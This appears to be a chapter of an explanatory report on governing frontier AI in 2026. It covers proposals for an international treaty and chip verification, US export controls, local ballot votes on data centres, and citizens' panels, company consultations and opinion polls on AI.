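Altman's rival Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more gradual approach when he addressed the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei wanted countries to begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said they would also need ways to assess one another's models and verify promises, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological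 weapons, however they are designed, but it has no means of verifying compliance, so the useful addition would be the tests.

Other proposals rely on trade. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify countries instead of companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national regulators. Members would neither buy AI products from uncertified countries nor sell them chips. O'Keefe's plan "Chips for Peace", as described by Hatz, would combine domestic regulation with a promise to share AI's benefits, and would deny chips to countries that stayed out. Such a club could enforce its rules better than the IAEA can, but it would give the countries that control the chips great power over the rest.

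Most works on the nuclear model in Hatz's review also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster than international agencies do, and private companies build most of it. Governments in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Many researchers therefore favour several overlapping bodies. An arrangement roughly like this has emerged, though none of its bodies can carry out inspections yet.

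### A draft treaty that caps training

The most restrictive detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

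The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

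Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of that size would reach the monitoring threshold in

10²² ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 18 days. It would take a hundred times as long, about five years, to reach the level of the ban. One small cluster could therefore break the approval rule within weeks, but it would be far too slow for a banned run.

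A council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, with room to add other powers later, and a technical body would run the checks. Members would restrict chip exports to non-members and could use sanctions and visa bans against a country that refused to comply. If necessary, they would disrupt its AI projects, which could presumably mean sabotage or a military strike.

The treaty could start to work only once both leading countries had joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody made others comply, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They accept that the political will does not yet exist, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

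A more recent problem is that the draft treats existing AI as safe enough to keep. The models that broke into outside companies in 2026 would remain in use with their current abilities. The treaty could stop developers from training stronger models, but countries would still need ordinary safety rules for the ones they kept.

### How inspectors could check

The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets out three tasks for inspectors: finding the computers, checking that known computers are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a developer's test results are genuine.

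The first task could begin with a register of chips. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so each one could receive an entry in the register before it left the factory, and owners would report where they kept it. Inspectors would not need to look at them all. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the probability that at least one is missing is

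1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This only works for chips on the register. Inspectors could account for every declared chip and still miss a secret supply, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq before 1991. To find one, governments would have to combine sales records, intelligence, satellite images and electricity data. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide because it needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, but a cluster of 16 needs only about 22 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary office building.

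Inspectors at a known data centre would have to distinguish training from everyday use. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions on its own. Inspectors could look at how the chips are connected, or limit the connections between groups. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access at first. They hope tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later do some of the monitoring, so fewer inspectors would need to enter buildings that hold commercial secrets.

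Employees may be the best source of information about work that leaves no obvious physical trace. A large secret project needs many skilled people, and the draft treaty would use interviews and whistleblower protections to learn what they know. The Paris Call also promises confidential whistleblower channels. These would probably work better in countries where employees can safely accuse the government.

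### What could escape them

A limit on computing power weakens as training becomes more efficient. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years after the treaty began, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would reach the performance that had initially taken 8 × 10²⁴, which is twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1.

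For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the same problem, that controlling chips alone would let progress continue through better data and algorithms. But research may involve only a few people with a whiteboard and a modest computer, so the research restrictions would be much harder to verify than the chip restrictions. They would also require governments to forbid some scientific work because of its ideas, which biologists accepted for recombinant DNA only in a short list of experiments.

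Developers might also spread their training across many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach the banned level in 18 days if they worked together perfectly. Slow internet connections currently make this inefficient. Research on training across distant computers could remove that obstacle, so the draft would restrict that research too.

Theft is simpler still, because a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are just a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Anyone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released, can skip the training that inspectors are watching for. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

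### Chips and enriched uranium

Researchers who want to control chips often compare them with the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, use the logic of the comparison but acknowledge that it fails in places, because chips are harder to detect and released weights have no close nuclear equivalent. The comparison below adds further differences.

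| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A uranium bomb is impossible without it | Large training runs need thousands, but better methods reduce the number |
| Producers | A few mostly state-owned enrichment companies | Very few companies, with most production in Taiwan |
| Detection | Radioactive, with traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth | Not radioactive, and similar to other computer equipment |
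| Amount that causes alarm | 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed figure |
| Peaceful use | Most power stations use a grade too weak for bombs | The same chips can do medical research or train a dangerous model |
| Ageing | Usable for centuries | Far behind newer chips within several years |
| Final product | Every new bomb needs more uranium | Anyone who has the weights can copy a model |

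Controlling chips is therefore a good way to control large training runs, but not AI in general. The row on peaceful use is probably the biggest problem. Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot from the level of enrichment, but AI inspectors could learn almost nothing about how a chip is being used from its type. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, studied the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles and concluded that verification depends on making permitted and forbidden systems easy to tell apart. It would help if chips could report whether they had been used in a large training run.

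AI chips become outdated, which helps inspectors. A country that hid plutonium in 1990 still has it, but chips hidden in 2026 will be much less useful by 2032, unless better training methods make up for their age. Most of the methods needed to verify an AI agreement do not exist yet, but Baker, who examined how governments verified nuclear arms agreements, argues that governments could reduce the difficulties with AI to a level they have managed before if they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

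### Export controls: limits without an agreement

The United States already restricts China's access to computing power without China's consent. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to export the most advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. The rules also apply to foreign companies, because they cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to stay within the limits, and in 2023 the department tightened the rules. In December 2025 President Trump used the restrictions as a bargaining tool, agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

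The controls left a large gap because a Chinese company could rent chips in another country without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The treaty proposals also assume that limits on chips can slow a capable developer, and US export controls on chips are an early test of that assumption. The United States could impose these controls without years of negotiation. But they restrict only Chinese companies, so they may widen the American lead but do not by themselves make frontier AI safer. They also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, and the chips made there might never appear on an international register.

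The new rule took effect eight days after Bessent announced the dialogue with China. American officials may see the two policies as compatible, since pressure can get a rival to negotiate. But in Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues draw on the Baruch Plan of 1946 to warn that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. After four years of export controls, China could easily see an American plan for chip inspections as unfair in this way.

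### Whether a treaty would do more harm than good

Trump objects that limits would help China win. This is a persuasive argument against limiting only the United States, but a treaty would bind both countries. Whether China would cheat is a harder question. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a promise without verification can leave the more honest country worse off. Supporters of a treaty mostly agree, which is why they focus so much on chips.

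An inspection agency that knew the location and use of every large computer would hold valuable commercial and military secrets, and a government could use the same inspection system to control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would leak some information, mean giving up useful technology and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present race is more dangerous. Whether they are right depends largely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They say many experts put the probability at around 10 per cent, and someone who thinks it is closer to one in a million could reasonably find the treaty's drawbacks far too great.

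Enforcement could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose strategy Hatz describes, expect rival powers to deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. This might work without a treaty, but a country could mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project. Attacks can also make verification harder, as when inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the air strikes on the country. An agreed inspection system would at least give governments better information before they considered an attack.

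Poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that MIRI's council would begin with two members and most governments would have to obey limits they had no part in setting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years despite a similar inequality, but India never joined. Guterres's framework would give every country a voice, but it would be slower to negotiate, and the two countries that matter most could ignore it.

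A model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz also reviews, suggests that cooperating on safety research without restraining the race, which governments might prefer, can increase the total risk. Better safety methods may encourage developers to release less mature systems sooner, and the danger is particularly great when the competitors are close together. The model is simplified and does not show that safety research is harmful in practice, but it is a reason to doubt that common tests would be enough if nothing limited the speed of the race.

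Researchers also disagree about the best time for a treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues think the major powers must first come to see restraint as in their own interest, as the nuclear superpowers eventually did. Scher and colleagues warn that delay will make verification harder, as chips spread to more places and more companies learn to make them. If both are right, governments could become willing to sign a treaty at about the time it becomes impossible to verify.

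## Local votes on data centres in 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. Data centres are large buildings full of servers and storage equipment. AI companies need them to train and run models, but *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) explains that cloud storage and cryptocurrency have also increased demand.

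### What was on the ballots

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election-tracking site Ballotpedia. In the only other contest, in Harwood, North Dakota, voters defeated a restrictive measure.

| Type of measure | Contests | Where | Result |
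|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
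| Advisory question opposing data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centres | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission or terms for a particular site | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Defeated |
| Stricter review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

The partial bans mostly target large sites. For example, four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Grove City instead requires a public vote on any project that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

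According to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's guide, a yes vote meant limiting data centres in 28 of the 41 contests and supporting them in the other 13. Voters approved 27 of the 28 limits and rejected all 13 measures supporting data centres, so they were evidently not just voting yes or no out of habit.

Six earlier votes in 2026 also favoured limits. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require a referendum before the city creates a tax incremental district worth more than $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In such a district, the city pays for roads, pipes and other project costs and recovers the money from the extra property tax the project brings in. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres, and voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, overturned a rezoning for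 one. In an advisory vote, 87 per cent of voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, opposed data centres. The other two votes were in Canterbury and Nottingham, New Hampshire.

The developers had a clear win on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas, where Serverfarm was already building a data centre. Voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for it, as Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The city will lease the project to Serverfarm's companies, which will make agreed payments instead of ordinary taxes. But the financing vote did not directly decide whether the data centre would be built, as McCauley (2026) pointed out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Ballotpedia counts the bonds as two measures, which brings the year's total to 49, of which 46 were votes for limits.

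Two more towns scheduled votes for later in December. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on the 8th on whether to impose a 180-day moratorium on data centres of at least 2,500 square feet. Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on the 15th on whether to ban data centres using 25 megawatts or more.

### Who got to vote

According to Montminy, 31 of the 38 measures that had qualified for a ballot by September came from residents' petitions. People seldom collect signatures against a project that their neighbours like, so the results overstate how unpopular data centres are across the country. But most people probably do oppose them, at least in Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 November contests. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

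Some petitions never led to a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. Campaigners in Joplin, also in Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against a new data centre ordinance that they thought was too weak. The council repealed the ordinance rather than hold a vote, and the mayor noted that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

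No state held a statewide vote on data centres in 2026. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would have banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, but its supporters had only from late March until 1 July to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or more than 4,000 a day. They didn't collect enough and now hope for a vote in November 2027. In August, Massachusetts campaigners filed a proposal that could reach voters in 2028. It would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data centre before the developer could get a permit. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium. Local measures followed, which MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, describes as an alternative route.

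Californians did not vote on a broader AI proposal either. In January, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media announced a ballot measure on children's use of AI, but they later dropped it to seek a law from the legislature.

### Janesville: a vote after the project had failed

The developer Viridian Partners proposed 11 data centre buildings in Janesville, Wisconsin, on the site of a General Motors car plant that closed in 2008. The project would use 800 megawatts and cost $8 billion, Ballotpedia News (2026) reported in February. Residents petitioned for a rule requiring voter approval for any project on the site costing more than $450 million. At $10 million per megawatt, the price of Viridian's plan, the rule would apply to any data centre larger than 45 megawatts.

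The city council unanimously put the petition on the November ballot, although officials warned it might violate state law. Some residents argued that waiting until November gave the city time to advance the project before the vote. Others urged the council to adopt the limit immediately, saying the public deserved a direct say, according to Wisconsin Radio Network's *Residents petition for former GM site sent to November ballot*.

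The project fell through before the vote, and by June the city was using a survey to collect ideas for the site (Rock County Alliance, 2026, *City Launches GM/JATCO Redevelopment Project Website and Community Survey*). The campaign was therefore about who should control whatever came next. Supporters said the rule would make the city more accountable. Business groups replied that the site already needed $30 million of environmental cleanup and that a compulsory referendum would drive investors away. The measure passed with 62.82 per cent of the vote, according to unofficial results (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

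The new rule is binding, and if voters reject a plan, the developer needs another referendum for the next one. The rule also covers factories and housing, so the business groups' worry is reasonable, though few projects of either kind cost $450 million. A court could still strike it down, and business groups have already sued Port Washington over a similar measure. The prospect of a vote may have made the site less attractive, but the vote itself cannot have stopped Viridian's project.

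### Harwood: the one exception

Harwood has about 940 people and lies ten miles from Fargo. In September 2025 its council rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a multibillion-dollar data centre for Oracle to use. Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives there, said residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*).

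Swartz worried about noise, partly because an elementary school stands about a mile from the site. He and other residents formed a group, Voices of Harwood, which drafted an amendment to the city's charter. The amendment would have required an independent review, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve a large industrial project. Applied Digital said it already held town halls and one-on-one meetings that went well beyond the legal requirements.

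On 3 November the amendment lost by 325 votes to 105. It would not have banned anything or affected Applied Digital's existing project, so the many headlines that treated the result as a vote for data centres were too simple. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, said that it would also have applied to other businesses and that the reviews would have cost too much for such a small city (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). A resident who disliked the data centre could have agreed with him. The developer did not have to change its plans, and the site was due to be fully operational in 2027.

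Construction had already begun in Harwood and Clarksville, the two places where developers got the result they wanted. This looks like Collingridge's entrenchment on a small scale, since jobs and tax revenue become harder to give up once a project is under way. But Port Washington voted two to one for limits while a $15 billion campus for Oracle and OpenAI was being built there. None of these votes could have stopped construction that had already begun. Port Washington's measure also applied only to future projects, and it left the campus's $458 million tax district unchanged, according to Gigafact's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* (2026).

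### What a town can and cannot control

American towns usually control land use, and their voters used that power to block the rezoning of fields, cap the electricity a site may draw, and demand a say in tax breaks. A local ban is as final within the town's borders as Austria's nuclear referendum was nationally, because a developer cannot build there without a site and a permit.

But the town has practically no control over what happens inside the building. None of the measures set rules for which models a company may train or how it must test them. A limit of 25 megawatts is also much looser than it sounds. It is enough to run roughly 18,000 H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in

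10²⁵ ÷ (18,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 16 days. A town could therefore keep out every large data centre and still host the training of a model that the EU regulates as potentially dangerous. Nor can California's cities fill the gap with their own rules on catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids it.

A local ban on data centres keeps away noise and heavy water use, which mostly affect the neighbourhood, but it is less effective against higher electricity bills. A utility serves many towns, and state regulators usually approve its prices. If a developer builds ten miles away instead, the residents who turned it away may still help pay for the new power lines.

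### Whether projects stop or move

Most of the evidence on this comes from Wisconsin projects that ended without a referendum. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia in October 2025, citing "community feedback", but said it would look for another nearby, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Citing Opposition, Microsoft Cancels Caledonia Data Center* (2025). Wisconsin Watch reported that Cloverleaf Infrastructure left the town of Carlton after residents objected but remained interested in building elsewhere in that part of the state. Another developer abandoned a plan in Greenleaf.

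These cases suggest that local opposition is fairly effective at stopping individual projects but much less effective at reducing the total amount of construction. There are only a handful of cases, and nobody has yet had time to measure how the November votes affected construction. Even the large project cancelled in Janesville, at $8 billion, would have been only about 1 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

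If enough towns refuse, though, sites with good power connections could become scarce, and developers would have to pay more or wait longer. Developers already seem worried, since after the midterms OpenAI and others were trying to rebrand data centres and promising more benefits to towns that accept them, according to Rogelberg. Such promises may not be enough, as the Wisconsin village of DeForest turned down a $12 billion project even though its developer had offered wider-ranging investments and protections than any other had (Kertscher 2026, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*).

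### Electricity bills or AI itself

Most reporters attributed the results to the data centres' local effects. Trapnell listed noise and the sites' use of water, electricity and land. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasised utility costs and pollution. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought that voters were also angry about learning of projects "way after the fact", and Harwood's campaigners said something similar about their own town.

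David Krueger argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) that this misses the main point, which is that voters want a pause on AI development itself. Krueger researches AI at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a group that warns about AI's risks. He cites national polls in which Americans favour a pause, and the victories of two candidates for governor who had called for a moratorium on data centres: Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Kelly Ayotte in New Hampshire.

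The polls are Krueger's best evidence, but they cannot show why people voted as they did on a local measure. The candidates are weaker evidence, because a moratorium on data centres would appeal just as much to someone worried about electricity bills as to someone worried about AI. Another national poll found that more than half of midterm voters considered "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor, but it did not separate concern about AI from concern about data centres.

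A rough comparison within Illinois suggests that mentioning AI in the ballot question made little difference. Joliet's advisory question mentioned data centres that would power artificial intelligence, and nearly 80 per cent voted no. Four townships in Madison County asked about data centres in general, and between 74 and 83 per cent voted no, according to figures in Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. Similar results would be expected if people were voting on local effects, but also if voters already associated data centres with AI.

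The measures fit the local explanation better. They set limits in acres, megawatts and gallons, and most would apply equally to a data centre that only stored photographs. Some voters surely wanted AI to slow down as well, and a local ban was the only relevant choice on their ballot. Krueger accepts that a ban was a poor tool for that purpose. Krueger and 26 other researchers propose that governments halt production of the chips used to train AI and have factories make chips that can only run approved models, and a town council has no power to do either.

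## Citizens' panels, company consultations and opinion polls on AI

The data centre votes of 2026 left it unclear whether people objected to the buildings or to AI itself. Pollsters, AI companies and a few governments have asked the public about AI more directly. But their polls and panels are only advisory, so whoever commissions them can usually ignore the results.

### How a citizens' panel works

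To form a citizens' panel, often called a citizens' assembly when it is large, organisers invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. (Cambridge's city manager instead picked the members of the 1976 review board personally.) Over several weekends, the panel's members question specialists and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

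Citizens' panels aim to find out what the public would think if it had time to study a question. But most people who are invited decline, so the members are probably more interested in politics than the general public. The organisers also choose the speakers and usually the question.

### Ireland's assembly and France's

Ireland's constitution had banned almost all abortion since 1983, and few politicians wanted to reopen the subject. In 2016 the government handed it to an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge. A polling company recruited the citizens to reflect the electorate. They spent five weekends on the subject, and in April 2017, 64 per cent of those voting said that abortion should be lawful regardless of the woman's reasons. A parliamentary committee endorsed much of their advice. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved removing the ban from the constitution, and parliament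 then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

Only the referendum bound the government, and parliament could have ignored the assembly's report. The assembly was a good guide to how the electorate would vote, but Irish opinion had been moving for years, so the assembly may have done more to show politicians that they could safely support change than to persuade anybody.

President Macron promised the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, who were chosen by lot, that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. In June 2020 they produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and the government and parliament weakened or dropped many more. In early 2021 the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

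The difference probably comes largely from the questions each group was asked. Ireland's assembly dealt with one constitutional clause that only a referendum could change, so its advice led naturally to a vote. The French members had to redesign much of the economy, so every ministry and industry had something to resist. Macron also had no legal obligation to keep his promise.

### Public panels on AI

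Panels on AI have mostly been small. In November 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 people, chosen at random, to follow the events around the Bletchley Park summit. The panel called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens involved. Belgium's government convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends in 2024 to advise on European AI policy.

A panel run by Taiwan's digital ministry had a more concrete result. In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the volunteers. They met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Parliament could act quickly because the harm was familiar and few voters would defend the advertisements.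 None of these three panels had any power over how a company trains a frontier model.

### What the companies asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans voted online on short rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. Anthropic kept the rules that had broad support, merged duplicates, edited the wording, and trained a research model on the result. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies and wants companies to hold more of them, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own rules.

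The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its models. A small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but without a public consultation.

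Meta's Community Forums came closer to a citizens' panel because people talked to one another. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, in an event that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run. Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, covered generative AI, including how long chatbots should keep data and what they should disclose about themselves to users. Meta used the results to inform its policies and products but had not promised to follow them.

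OpenAI first paid others to experiment, through a 2023 programme called Democratic Inputs to AI that funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it never grew to anything like the scale OpenAI could support. In August 2025 the company published its own study, which it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked alternative answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The two mostly matched, and OpenAI revised the document in some places where they did not. It decided alone to reject other changes, such as looser limits on political messages tailored to particular audiences, though it may well have been right to do so.

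In the largest exercise, which required the least judgement from participants, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 of Anthropic's users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took place over one week in 2025, in 159 countries and 70 languages. A company can learn a great deal about its customers this way, but the method leaves out people who avoid AI or have lost work to it.

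### The Democracy Levels scale

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, to measure how much power an organisation has handed over. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

| Level | Role of the public process | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them alone |
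| L1 | Advice | The company interprets a panel's recommendations as it likes |
| L2 | A complete decision | The panel's rules apply unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | A binding decision | The panel's rules apply if they are feasible |
| L4 | Binding decisions that start automatically | A panel meets whenever a set condition arises |
| L5 | Control of the process itself | The public system also decides when and how panels meet |

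Ovadya and colleagues place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at L1. Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had fixed its rules for editing and rejecting suggestions in advance. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts. It is at L4 for its rulings on those decisions because they regularly bind the company. But the board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level does not make a process democratic. On the same scale, the Irish assembly was at L1, and the French one would have been at about L2 if Macron had kept his promise.

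The scale applies to one decision at a time, so a company could give users complete control over a chatbot's manners (L5) and still be at L0 on whether to train a more powerful model.

### Votes at every stage of development

Most of the company exercises concerned how a model should behave once it exists. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. It says the people affected should have a say in each decision, starting with whether anyone should build an AI system for a given purpose, then the choice of training data, labels, design and objectives, whether to release the system, and the principles it follows in use. For each choice, the paper looks for a suitable voting method in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences.

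Suppose five groups are asked what safety threshold a system must meet before release, and they would tolerate 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 dangerous answers per 1,000. The average is 1.72 and the median, or middle answer, is 1. If the last group exaggerates and says 50, the average rises to 10.72 but the median stays at 1. Bachmann and colleagues therefore recommend methods based on the median, which give people less reason to exaggerate.

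If voters choose ten rules for a chatbot's constitution and 70 per cent of them share one outlook, a simple count could give the majority all ten. Proportional methods would give a united minority of 30 per cent about three. Anthropic's exercise instead looked for rules with broad agreement. This is safer for a chatbot that everyone will use, but it can leave out something a minority cares about strongly.

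Nobody has tested the proposed framework on a working system. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who should count as affected and how people without technical training could form a view on, say, a model's architecture. They also assume that each use needs separate permission. That suits a program that sorts job applications, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer cannot foresee.

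### Who writes the question

The main objection to company consultations is that the company chooses the subject and may ignore the answer. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs decides where they are welcome. They think the public should first decide whether it wants AI that matches people at every mental task. They also expect that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that investment will determine its priorities, whatever its charter promises.

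The record mostly supports them. Anthropic asked what rules a chatbot should follow, Meta asked about bullying and chatbots, and OpenAI asked which answers people preferred. None asked how fast to build stronger models or whether to stop. The companies acted on some answers, so the exercises were more than publicity, but they only made changes that required them to give up little.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta's AI laboratory, reply that governments are slow and some are themselves undemocratic, while developers know more about their own systems and operate across borders. These are good reasons for companies to consult people, but they don't answer the complaint about who sets the agenda. A company could address the risk of ignored answers by committing itself in advance, at L2 or above, but somebody else would have to set the question. Frazier's proposal to reserve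 federal contracts for models whose constitution a citizens' council has approved would partly achieve this.

Governments, like companies, can ignore citizens' panels, as France's did, but the French could at least vote against Macron's party in response. People who dislike an AI company's decision can stop using its products, but its models can still affect others.

### Why the polls range from 55 to 77 per cent

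Opinion polls are not binding either, but pollsters can ask about the pace of AI development without a company's permission. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Four options for AI companies, including to "slow down developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 77%: 30% stop, 47% slow down |
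| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US is too quick, too slow or about right | 59% too quickly |
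| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55%: 12% stop, 43% slow down |

Chance cannot explain the range. The highest and lowest polls differ by 22 points, and their margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points respectively, give a margin of about 4.3 points for that difference. Events cannot explain much of it either, because the two polls took place within a fortnight of each other, after the summer's hacks.

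The difference in wording is a better explanation. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems, gave safety as a reason to slow down, and included a point at which development could resume. CBS asked about research and development in general and mentioned no danger, so slowing down may have sounded like giving up useful work.

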